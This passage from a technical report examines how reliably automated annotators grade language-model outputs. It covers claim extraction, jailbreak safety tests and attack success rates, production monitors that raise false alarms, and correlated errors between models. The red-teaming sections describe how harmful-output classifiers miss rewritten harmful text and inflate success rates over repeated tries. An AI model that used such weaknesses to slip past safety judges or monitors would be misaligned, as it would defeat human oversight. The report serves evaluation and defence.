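The score is the share of claims with none of these outcomes. The table compares Claimify with three other methods, all running on GPT-4o. The last column is based on Google searches.

| Method | Claims entailed | Checkable sentences that yielded a claim | Uncheckable sentences left alone | Checkable pieces covered | Adequate context |
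|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 93.9% | 88.3% | 87.6% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 67.8% | 97.9% | 56.1% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 99.5% | 6.5% | 87.4% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 99.6% | 2.7% | 92.2% | 78.4% |

VeriScore's claims were the most faithful, but it left out 44% of the checkable pieces. A team that checked only whether the extracted claims were accurate would miss this omission. DnD covered the most, but it extracted claims from nearly every sentence, including opinions and advice, and about one claim in nine did not follow from the text. Claimify had the best balance, though its coverage figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers excluded sentences that it had dropped as ambiguous. A user would lose any claims in those sentences.

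GPT-4o both extracted the claims and graded them, so the human checks on the grader are important. For entailment, the researchers labelled 80 claims themselves and disagreed with GPT-4o on five. In three of those, GPT-4o had accepted a claim that the text didn't support. That is about 4% of the sample, while the reported share of unsupported claims for Claimify is 1%. The check therefore shows that the grader is broadly reliable, but it is too coarse to confirm that 99% of Claimify's claims are supported.

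For coverage, they reviewed 806 of GPT-4o's labels and disagreed with 25. In 24 of these, GPT-4o had marked information as covered when the claims left it out. The disagreement rate is only 3%, but nearly all the errors make coverage look better than it is. GPT-4o must also have missed more than 3% of the real omissions, because many of the 806 labels were for information that the claims did cover.

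Outside knowledge caused several of the grader's mistakes. One answer mentioned the Curiosity rover without saying who built it. The extracted claim called it "NASA's Curiosity rover", which is true, and the grader accepted this as following from the text. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) similarly found that models looking for unsupported details in summaries often overlooked true ones, apparently because these matched the models' existing knowledge. When the extractor adds such a detail and the grader accepts it, the two share an error. The error also makes the evaluated model look more accurate, since each true addition adds a correct claim to the total.

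Newer systems still rely on automated grading. *TriQua* (2026) scores its extraction with two automatic checks, but uses the scores to compare methods, not to replace human labels.

An earlier system, *REFCHECKER* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024), used the same approach with a smaller human check. It extracted claims as triplets of a subject, a relation and an object. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each triplet as faithful or not and supplied any missing ones, so the researchers could calculate precision (here, the share of extracted claims that are faithful) and recall (the share of the text's claims that the extractor found). People then evaluated 30 samples and agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 93.7% of the precision judgements and 91.9% of the recall judgements.

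Thirty samples can reveal a large difference between extractors but can't settle a close comparison. Both the people and GPT-4 Turbo put Mixtral's recall at about 85%, well below GPT-4's 92%. But GPT-4 Turbo rated GPT-4's recall slightly higher than Claude 2's (92.5% against 91.8%), while the people rated Claude 2's higher (94.5% against 92.2%). GPT-4 Turbo may have been biased towards its own model family, or the difference may be due to chance.

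A random sample of 30 responses can also miss a rare but systematic fault. If the grader mishandles one response in 20, there is a 21% chance that the sample includes no example of the fault. If it mishandles one in 50, the chance is 55%.

### Real text from the wrong place

In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) found that language models' extraction errors were rarely inventions in one kind of long document, although people often assume they are. Qian had models read 315 reports on hacking campaigns and list the groups responsible, the software vulnerabilities they used and their methods of attack. Qian preregistered the audit, fixing the main tests and thresholds before running it.

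On the 93 reports held back for testing, the two main models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, found 81% to 98% of the items on the reference list, depending on the model and type of item. But only 6% to 34% of the items they extracted were on that list. GLM-5.3-Flash listed about 15 vulnerabilities per report, while the reference list never had more than two for any report.

To find out what the extra items were, Qian sampled 360 candidates from the test reports and weighted the results to represent the full set. Background mentions, which are names that appeared in the report but did not belong to the attack in question, made up 65.6%. Another 19.9% were relevant to the attack but outside the reference list, which covered only the main items, so they reflect a codebook choice more than an extraction error. Only 1.2% had no support in the text.

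Qian describes these as shares of the false positives, but the published categories add up to 100% only if they include the 12.7% of candidates that matched the reference list. Without those matches, background mentions account for about 75% of the false positives, items outside the list for 23% and inventions for 1.4%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

Two language models from companies whose models were not under test assigned the labels, and a third settled disagreements. The first two had a kappa of 0.79 excluding borderline cases and 0.68 including them. No person had checked a sample, so the division between background mentions and relevant items could reflect a misreading that the labelling models shared. The 1.2% figure for inventions depends less on the models' judgement because it comes largely from a text search. Qian made that search lenient, so the figure is a lower bound.

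In a further experiment that supports the main finding, Qian inserted a sentence about a fake vulnerability into 45 reports and stated that it was unrelated to the case. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still linked the vulnerability to the attack in 26.7% of the reports, and GLM-5.3-Flash did so in 4.5%.

Chausson and Ross found similar errors in claims extracted from tweets. Most were claims that the model had inferred from a tweet, such as "FIFA is corrupt" from one blaming FIFA for enabling a situation. The model also sometimes took sarcasm literally or attributed a quotation to the person quoting it. But every claim it listed was correct for at least one tweet in the batch.

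Searching the source for the extracted words won't catch errors like these, because the words do appear there. The reviewer has to check whether the source makes the same claim about the same subject. If the ferry answer had also described a neighbouring ferry that closed in 1958, a text search would accept an extracted claim that the Wexby ferry closed in 1958. The fact check would then flag an error that the evaluated model had not made.

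### When a failed extraction counts as zero

Sometimes an extraction produces no usable list of claims because a program rejects the format or one of the quotations. If the team records that output as containing no false claims, it counts a technical failure as evidence of accuracy.

*From Prompt to Variable* (Gun, 2026) measured the effect in financial documents. Four language models read 15,600 annual reports by US companies and recorded, among other things, whether the section on risks mentioned an economic shock such as the 2008 financial crisis. The models had to support every record with a quotation. Originally, the program rejected the whole response if one quotation failed its check. For Skyworks Solutions, 4 of 32 quotations about risk factors failed, so the program also discarded the findings about shocks, which had passed their own checks.

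Gun then applied a different rule to the same stored responses, accepting or rejecting each type of finding separately. The share of risk sections for which all four models had accepted findings on current and past shocks rose from 77.6% to 98.6%.

Counting rejected responses as zeros understates the share that record a shock. Let r be the share of responses that the program accepts, q the share of accepted responses that record a shock, and p the share of rejected responses that would have recorded one. The full share is rq + (1 − r)p, but counting rejections as zeros gives only rq. In Gun's data, 65.3% of the longer risk sections would then be reported as mentioning a shock. With separate acceptance, the figure is between 86.3% and 87.9%.

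Dropping the rejected responses can also bias the result, because they differ from the rest. The original rule kept 48% of the longer sections from 2000 and 85% of those from 2025, so counting rejections as zeros could make shocks appear to rise over time. Gun advises recording a failed extraction as missing, never as zero. For the ferry answer, that means reporting the number of false claims as unknown.

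Many of the rejections were also unnecessary. Gun cites a companion study of ten other models in which only 50.6% of quotations matched the source exactly. Ignoring differences in spacing, typography and capital letters raised the share to 95.6%. A failed exact match is therefore weak evidence that the model made up the quotation.

When a quotation doesn't match the source, some programs replace it with the most similar passage there. Two readers judged 100 such replacements. They agreed that 74 kept the meaning and 7 changed it, and were unsure or disagreed about the other 19. A team that repairs quotations this way should keep the originals so that someone can check the replacements against them.

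A record can quote its source exactly and still be wrong. Two language models reviewed samples of the accepted shock records and judged that only 25% to 44% met the full definition, which required the shock to have affected the company. No human coders checked these judgments.

The rules around a model can also cause omissions. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, looked for limits that lenders had placed on companies' finances. Of the filings in which all four models found no limit, about one in 20 did contain one. All 16 misses in the sample came from rules that the models shared, such as which part of the filing to read, so replacing the model would not have fixed them.

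### Recall against an incomplete list

Recall figures depend on the list of claims or errors that a team treats as complete. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that one annotator's list is ever complete. In the study, models and people marked the exact words in a text that contained an error or a propaganda technique. The researchers then checked a sample of these annotations and rated 49.5% of 216 model annotations and 45.3% of 108 human annotations as correct. The human sample covered only one of the two tasks, so these figures don't show that the models were better.

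The model annotations that the researchers rated as correct overlapped the human ones by only 24%, measured in characters. Ignoring disagreements about the type of error raised the overlap to 51%. So the people had not marked about half of the text that the models correctly marked. Some of this gap arose because the models and the people marked phrases of different lengths for the same error, but the people also missed real errors.

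Suppose a set of texts contains 100 errors. A person and a model each correctly mark 60 of them, and 36 errors are on both lists. Measured against the person's list, the model's precision is 36 out of 60, or 60%, although every error it marked was real. Its recall is also 60%, which matches its true recall only because the two found errors independently.

If the person and the model both tend to notice the same obvious errors, the model might find 54 of the 60 errors on the person's list. Its measured recall would then be 90%, although its true recall is still 60%. When two annotators mark only real errors, low overlap shows that each list is incomplete, but overlap may also be high because both missed the same errors. Someone should check each unmatched annotation against the text before counting it as a false alarm, as Kasner and colleagues did. This corrects the precision figure and adds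 the real errors that only the model found to the reference list, but the list will still lack any errors that both missed.

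## Classifying outputs in safety tests: false alarms and missed vulnerabilities

Most safety tests need no list of claims because the annotator labels each output as a whole. Testers send the evaluated model requests that it should refuse, such as asking for help with fraud, and often alter them to get past its safeguards. This is called red teaming, and each attempt is called an attack. The annotator then decides whether the output is harmful. A positive is a harmful output, so false alarms make the model look less safe than it is, while misses make it look safer.

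### From labels to an attack success rate

Testers usually report an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this is normally the share of requests that succeeded at least once, not the share of attempts that succeeded. Suppose a tester tries each of 100 requests ten times, and the annotator flags one output for each of 40 requests. The attack success rate is 40%, although the annotator flagged only 4% of the outputs.

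An attack method's success rate depends on the number of tries it gets. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one method scored 89% with 392 tries at each request and another scored 31% with one try.

With a single try per request, the annotator's errors affect the expected rate as follows:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

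If the evaluated model never produces a harmful output, the annotator's reported rate of harmful outputs is, on average, 1 − specificity. If all the model's outputs are harmful, the average reported rate equals the sensitivity, and in every other case it lies between these two limits.

Even an annotator that is equally accurate on two models can make one of them look safer. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both models have a true rate of 50% and the annotator is 80% accurate on each, yet it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. The reported rates differ because the annotator's sensitivity and specificity are 76% and 84% on the first model's outputs, but 90% and 70% on the second's. As an actual difference of this kind, Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two annotators often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made this mistake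 with other models.

### One classifier, several error rates

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) is an early check of automated safety tests. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues labelled over a thousand outputs by hand to test four tools that attack a model and judge the results, and found error rates as high as 37% in detecting successful attacks. In one case, a keyword rule treated a single word as a sign of refusal when the model was offering to comply.

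Language models can do better than keyword rules, but their errors vary widely. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested four annotators on 596 outputs, each labelled by three people. The outputs come from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. One annotator was HarmBench's own classifier, a language model trained to recognise harmful outputs, and the other three were small general-purpose models with a short prompt. The specificities and rates in this table are calculated from Gao's published figures.

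| Annotator | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported rate (true rate 45%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 87% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 99% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 99% | 3% |

Success rates measured on the same outputs ranged from 3% to 53%. If these error rates held elsewhere, the HarmBench classifier would give a rate of 16% for a model that never produced anything harmful, and Qwen2.5-7B would give 17% for a model that produced only harmful outputs.

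Gao did not tune the prompts, and larger models would probably miss less. But *Safety-Flag* (2026), which tested models as content moderators, also found that models with fewer false alarms tended to have more misses. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless content and missed 8% of harmful content, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%.

HarmBench's developers assembled the 596 outputs to validate their own classifier, so this test favours it. The classifier did worse in other tests. For *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 labelled outputs, half of them harmful, in three ordinary styles, such as a bulleted list. A person relabelled the rewritten outputs without seeing the original labels and matched at least 99% of them. The HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the harmful outputs in their original form but 36% in one of the new styles. That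 style also raised the miss rate of Google's ShieldGemma from 50% to 70%, but Meta's Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful outputs than before.

The HarmBench classifier missed 6 of the 50 harmful outputs in their original form and 18 after a rewrite that changed only their style. With so few outputs, these miss rates are rough. A model that happened to write in that style would appear safer than it is.

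Most studies label too few harmless-looking outputs to count misses directly. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) labelled every output, including those that no annotator had flagged. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, they report on 1,040 outputs from one type of attack on Llama 2 and Llama 3, of which they judged 48 (4.6%) harmful.

| Annotator | Misses (of 48) | False alarms | Reported rate (true rate 4.6%) |
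|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |

The HarmBench classifier's sensitivity was 56% here, against 97% in Gao's test. OpenAI Moderation caught 13 of the 48 harmful outputs, but the overall harm rate it gave was closer to the true rate than Llama Guard 3's because its false alarms offset its misses. GPT-4o, scoring outputs from 1 to 5, gave exactly the true rate of 4.6% when the cutoff for harm was 3, but its kappa of 0.65 implies 16 misses and 16 false alarms. When only the top score counted as harmful, the same scores gave a rate of 1.3%.

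The choice of annotator also changed which model looked safer. By the human labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rates were 4.4% and 1.9% by the HarmBench classifier's labels, and 3.5% and 7.7% by OpenAI Moderation's. The HarmBench classifier missed 14 cases in which Llama 3 produced misinformation, such as fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 32 of Llama 3's refusals, most of which were responses to requests about bombs or other weapons.

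Some of these disagreements reflect different definitions. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were responses to requests for misinformation. But flagging a refusal because it mentions a bomb is an error under any sensible definition. One of the researchers assigned all the human labels, and another person might have labeled some responses differently.

### Accuracy near chance on flagged outputs

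The largest of these checks is *A Coin Flip for Safety*, in which Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels. They tested four models on 100 requests from HarmBench: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and Qwen3 32B. They used five types of attack, ranging from asking directly to automated searches for prompts that get a model to comply.

The researchers screened the outputs with an annotator called StrongREJECT and had people label only those it flagged. The researchers labelled 2,370 of these themselves, and workers hired through Labelbox, a data-labelling company, labelled the other 4,272 after passing a ten-question quiz. The researchers reviewed 90 of the workers' labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the output was harmful. Partial compliance counted as harmful, even if the information in the output was wrong.

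Of the 6,642 outputs, 1,437 (22%) were harmful and 5,205 (78%) were harmless, so StrongREJECT's precision on this sample was only 22%. The paper's text swaps the two percentages.

Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other annotators: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. They used 2,746 of the labelled outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of attack and model, so guessing would be right half the time. The paper gives the annotators' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

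It attributes the poor results to three distribution shifts, meaning differences between the outputs used to validate an annotator and those it meets in a safety test:

- Attack shift: an attack can distort the model's output, so that it no longer resembles the harmful text the annotator learned to recognise.
- Model shift: each evaluated model has its own way of writing. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs and 58% of the larger Gemma model's.
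- Data shift: some kinds of harm are harder to judge than others. Subtle propaganda, for example, may be harder to recognise than explicit violence. Keeping only the 41 requests that the annotators judged best raised their average accuracy to 70%.

Changing the cutoff for harm would not have helped much. For JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B, the chance that a harmful output scored higher than a harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack. (This measure is called AUROC, and guessing gives 50%.)

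Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each reported attack success rate by the annotator's precision to see how false alarms affected it. In their main example, an attack that relies on many tries had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. Such an attack can try one request up to 10,000 times, which gives the annotator many chances to raise a false alarm.

Multiplying by precision removes false alarms from the reported rate but doesn't add back the misses. Gao recommends this correction for classifiers that flag too much. In Gao's data, it works for the HarmBench classifier, lowering the rate from 53% to 44%, close to the true 45%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it makes the error worse, lowering a rate that was already far too low from 8.4% to 7.9%.

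The correction is also crude when a request has several flagged outputs. If precision is 22% and the errors are independent, there is a 71% chance that at least one of five flagged outputs is really harmful. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. This helps less if the annotator makes the same mistake on similar answers to the same request.

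People labelled only the outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged, so the study can't show how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed, and the corrected success rates may be too low. Measuring the misses would require labelling a sample of the unflagged outputs as well.

The screening also removed most of the easy cases, such as plain refusals, so the finding of near-chance accuracy doesn't apply to safety testing as a whole. In the study by Wan and colleagues, all eight annotators labelled 918 of the 1,040 outputs harmless, and at most three of those were harmful. An annotator could guess on the remaining 122 and still be right about 94% of the time. But the attack success rate depends mostly on the harder outputs, so high overall accuracy is weak evidence that the rate is right.

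### How false alarms add up over many tries

An annotator can have excellent specificity and still give a badly inflated success rate if a test makes many tries at each request. Suppose the evaluated model never produces a harmful output, and the annotator wrongly flags 0.5% of outputs. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in K tries is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^K

If an annotator has a specificity of 99.5% and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a perfectly safe model is 39% in 100 tries and 99% in 1,000. In a test with 1,000 tries per request, attacks on that model would appear to succeed almost every time. The same specificity would look reassuring in an ordinary validation, which checks outputs one at a time.

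Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent. At the other extreme, the annotator might wrongly flag 10% of the outputs for one request in 20 and none for the rest. Its overall false-alarm rate would still be 0.5%, but the false success rate after 100 tries would be about 5%, instead of the 39% for independent errors. A team can't tell these situations apart from the specificity alone, so it has to check the labels for whole sets of tries.

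In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show how the number of tries affects the results of a real test. They sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. With one answer per request, all three evaluation methods gave a success rate of 0%. With 100 answers per request, a search for refusal phrases gave 100%, a trained classifier 80%, and Qwen3-30B with written criteria 50%. One of the researchers read the answers and put the true rate at about 42%.

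The manual estimate was informal, but it suggests that the model produced harmful answers to many requests it had at first refused. Repeated testing can therefore reveal failures that a single try would miss, but it can also add false alarms. The refusal search was especially unreliable because it counted any output without a refusal as a success, including incoherent text. For one type of attack in the same study, it reported success in 144 of 150 cases, while Qwen3-30B reported success in 4. The researchers reviewed 50 of the answers to that attack and found that 31 only restated the request.

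Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting how the success rate changes with the number of tries, and testing unaltered requests with the same number of tries as the attack. If the attack and the unaltered requests have similar success rates, the attack may add little beyond more chances for a real success or a false alarm.

### Why most flags are wrong when failures are rare

False alarms cause a different problem when an annotator monitors a system in everyday use, where real failures may be very rare. Suppose the annotator labels 100,000 outputs with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and 0.1% of the outputs contain a failure.

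| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a failure | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Contains no failure | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flags are real, so the precision is about 9%. The reported failure rate is 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, although the annotator is right about 99% of the outputs. In general,

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

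Better sensitivity would hardly improve precision here. Even if the annotator caught all 100 failures, its precision would be only 9%. Its specificity would have to rise from 99% to about 99.9% for half of its flags to be right.

A precision figure from a test set can therefore be misleading in a setting where failures are rarer. Gao measured a precision of 83.5% for the HarmBench classifier on a sample in which 45% of the outputs were harmful. With the same sensitivity and specificity, its precision would fall to 24% if only 5% were harmful. Multiplying a success rate by precision to correct for false alarms also gives the wrong answer if the precision comes from a different kind of sample.

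Test sets often contain far more failures than a deployed system would produce. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews 11 evaluations of detectors for AI agents that an attacker has taken over. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. The researchers also built detectors and estimated how they would perform if 2% of sessions were attacks. One had an AUROC of 0.879 but a precision of only 7.6%, which means about 12 false alerts for every real one.

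That precision also ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% as the researchers changed the share of harmless sessions that closely resembled attacks. A team therefore needs a realistic mix of harmless sessions as well as a realistic prevalence of attacks.

*HALLMARK* (2026) found a similar problem with models that check citations for errors. If 2% of citations were faulty, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right. Some models with higher sensitivity had even lower precision because they raised more false alarms.

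### What MagicSchool learned from its evaluators

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses language models to check its products' outputs for problems such as factual errors and poor handling of a student in distress. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that false alarms overwhelmed this monitoring. The evaluators flagged 140,000 failures over six months, and when a second model re-examined the flags, it failed to confirm 94% of them. Some of those flags may have been correct, since the second model could have missed real failures, but the result suggested a serious problem. In another incident, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day after a vendor upgraded the model behind the evaluator, and the team found that only the measurement had changed.

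The team revised 21 evaluators, each checking for one type of failure. It chose the best model for each evaluator and rewrote many instructions so that only clear or pervasive failures would count. It also had 16 evaluators judge each output up to three, four or five times and raise an alert only if every run found a failure.

To measure the effect, Rohlfs and colleagues ran the old and new evaluators on 2,482 synthetic test cases.

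| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Confirmed as real | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

The improvement is large enough that the overall conclusion is probably right, but the exact figures are less certain. The team used both fixed rules and human judgement to check the 4,002 earlier flags, while people checked all 88 later flags. This difference may partly explain why the number of confirmed failures rose even though the evaluators had become more lenient overall. The team had also strengthened some of the instructions. It chose the new settings using the same 2,482 cases, so the evaluators might do less well on new cases.

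The 49% precision also applies only to the test cases, which the team designed to be difficult because real failures were too rare in ordinary traffic to measure. If failures were ten times rarer in live use and the evaluators' error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 9%.

An evaluator can raise fewer flags simply by missing real failures, so the team also wrote 570 synthetic examples of egregious failures. In one, a student mentions thoughts of self-harm in an essay and the AI comments only on the writing. The new evaluators caught all 570, while some of the old ones had missed up to 27% of the cases for their type of failure. During development, the team also used the set to reject a version of the student safety instructions that passed a response ignoring a student's distress.

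This result shows that the changes did not stop the evaluators from catching obvious failures of the kinds the team had thought of, but the evidence is limited for some evaluators. One had only 12 cases, and a perfect score on 12 is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 73.5% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). For the evaluator with 79 cases, the lower end is 95.4%. The team had also rejected settings that did badly on these cases, so the perfect scores partly reflect that selection.

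The set provides almost no evidence about subtle failures because the team removed borderline cases. For most categories, it also removed cases on which people and language models disagreed. If the models made the same mistakes, this would have removed the examples that could reveal them.

Requiring every run to agree before flagging a failure makes the evaluator more likely to miss subtle ones. Suppose a single run catches an obvious failure 99% of the time and a subtle one 60% of the time. If five runs are independent and all must agree, the evaluator will catch 95% of the obvious failures but only 8% of the subtle ones. Testing it only on egregious failures would not reveal the lower rate.

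MagicSchool keeps cases with split verdicts on a separate, lower-priority list, so analysts can still look at them. Rohlfs and colleagues consider this trade-off reasonable for a system that helps staff improve products, but not appropriate for moderating conversations in real time. But the team can't tell from the 2,482 test cases how many subtle failures the evaluators now pass, because it checked only cases the evaluators had flagged.

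## Measuring how far the annotator repeats the evaluated model's mistakes

An annotator can catch most errors in a general test and still miss most of the errors that one model makes. To check for this, a team has to test the annotator on that model's mistakes and compare how often it catches the ones it would also have made with how often it catches the rest.

### A test on questions with known answers

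The test needs a set of questions whose answers people or an external check have already settled. The procedure is:

1. The evaluated model answers every question, and the team marks its answers against the reference.
2. The annotator answers the same questions without seeing the evaluated model's answers. It does this several times, because its answers may vary.
3. The team sorts the evaluated model's wrong answers according to whether the annotator usually gave the same wrong answer, a different wrong answer or the right one.
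4. The annotator labels all of the evaluated model's answers, using the same prompt as in the real measurement.
5. The team calculates the annotator's sensitivity for each group of wrong answers, and its specificity on the right ones.

Suppose the evaluated model gives 200 wrong answers, with these results.

| Annotator's own answer | Wrong answers by the evaluated model | Flagged | Sensitivity |
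|---|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| Different wrong answer | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Right answer | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| All | 200 | 126 | 63% |

The annotator flags 63% of all wrong answers, but only 20% of the wrong answers it would also have given. That second group has 60 answers, so the 95% confidence interval for the 20% figure is about 12% to 32%, and the drop from 63% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

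Part of the drop may come from the difficulty of the questions, because those the annotator gets wrong are probably harder and it might miss any wrong answer to them. The team can check this by having the annotator label a third model's wrong answers to the same 60 questions, using only answers that differ from the annotator's own. If it flags 36 of them (60%), then about 40 points of the 70-point drop come from the annotator making the same mistake as the evaluated model, and 30 from the difficulty of the questions. The split is approximate because the third model's mistakes may be easier to spot.

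Someone should also recheck the reference answer whenever both models give the same answer and it differs from the reference. If the reference is wrong, two correct answers will look like a shared error.

The questions should resemble those in the real measurement. A public benchmark may not cover the mistakes that matter there, and models may have memorised its answers. For longer outputs, such as summaries, the annotator can write its own, and a person can check it for the same mistake. Even a few attempts can be informative. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a small test in which an annotator that usually failed a task also praised the same mistake in the answers it judged.

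In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had language models solve problems from nine datasets, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions, and then label answers as correct or incorrect. Each model labelled its own answers, those of other models in its family and those of models from other families. The study's "false positive rate" is the share of wrong answers that the annotator accepted, which is the miss rate in this report.

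Among 21 models trained to follow instructions, the better a model was at solving the problems, the more of its own and its family's errors it missed. Better models tended to miss slightly fewer of the errors from other families. Problem difficulty may explain some of this, since strong models' errors are mostly on hard problems, while weaker models fail on easy ones too.

Lu and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that some newer models already check their work while answering. In their study, phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the outputs of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. The errors left in such a model's answers are ones its first check missed, so a second check by the same model adds little. The models studied had at most 72 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the study did not separate the errors the annotator would also have made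 from those it would not.

### Comparing two models' answers with CAPA

Researchers also measure how similar two models' errors are by comparing their answers to the same questions, without asking either model to label anything. Benchmark developers often publish these answers, so a team can compare several possible annotators before running the full test.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if they had the same accuracies but erred independently:

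CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

For multiple-choice questions, c_obs is the observed agreement, averaged over all questions. The agreement on each question is the sum, over its options, of the product of the two models' probabilities for that option. If only the models' final choices are available, c_obs is the share of questions on which they choose the same option.

The expected agreement is

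c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × m

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, or their accuracies if only final choices are available. The last term, m, is the chance that two wrong answers match, calculated as the average of 1 / (number of options − 1). A CAPA of zero means that the models agree as often as independent models would, and the maximum is 1.

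Suppose the evaluated model and the annotator each answer 100 questions with four options. Both are right on 70, only the evaluated model is right on 10, and only the annotator is right on 10. Both are wrong on the other 10, and they give the same wrong answer on 8 of these. The observed agreement is (70 + 8) / 100 = 0.78. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.653, so CAPA is 0.127 / 0.347, or about 0.37.

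The next table compares this result with other measures and with a case where the models are wrong on the same 10 questions but never give the same wrong answer.

| Measure | 8 identical wrong answers | No identical wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both are wrong | 80% | 0% |
| Share of the evaluated model's errors that the annotator repeats | 40% | 0% |
| CAPA | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Error consistency | 0.38 | 0.38 |

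Goel and colleagues built CAPA on an older measure, error consistency, which counts two wrong answers as agreement even if they differ and so gives both cases the same score. CAPA stays above zero in the second case because independent models would both be wrong on only 4 questions, not 10.

The 40% in the second row is the most useful figure for validating an annotator, because an annotator that accepts every answer it would have given itself will miss at least that share of the evaluated model's errors. CAPA can't be converted into a sensitivity, because it combines agreement on right and wrong answers and has the same value whichever model is the annotator. It is better suited to ranking candidate annotators.

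CAPA also assumes that all wrong options are equally plausible. If a question has one especially plausible wrong option, even unrelated models will often both choose it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, avoid this assumption by estimating chance agreement from other models' answers. For each pair among 38 models, they calculated how often the remaining 36 gave matching wrong answers to each question. Their measure is positive only if the pair shares more wrong answers than this baseline predicts.

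### Why weaker models look better and stronger ones worse

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* is the broadest study of how often models repeat each other's errors. It covers more than 350 models and draws mainly on two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's had 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models' answers to 14,042.

When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% of the time on Helm. If they had chosen at random among the wrong options, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time. Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than random choice would predict, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm. Tempting wrong options must account for some of this agreement, so the excess over random choice overstates how much of it is due to the models themselves.

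Differences between pairs are more informative because the questions are the same. After allowing for accuracy and other recorded features, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2 points more often on Helm. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where predicted agreement was about 13 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any link between them.

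The researchers then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, which simulates an annotator that accepts an answer only if it would have given the same one. Each of these annotators tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, and to understate the accuracy of stronger ones.

The reason becomes clear from the two ways in which such an annotator can be wrong. It misses an error when both models give the same wrong answer, and it raises a false alarm when the evaluated model is right and the annotator would have been wrong. The error in the reported accuracy is therefore

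reported accuracy − true accuracy = share of misses − share of false alarms

where both shares are out of all questions. Suppose an annotator with 80% accuracy marks two models on 1,000 questions, and each model gives the same wrong answer as the annotator on 60% of the questions that both get wrong.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 560 | 760 |
| Only the annotator right | 240 | 40 |
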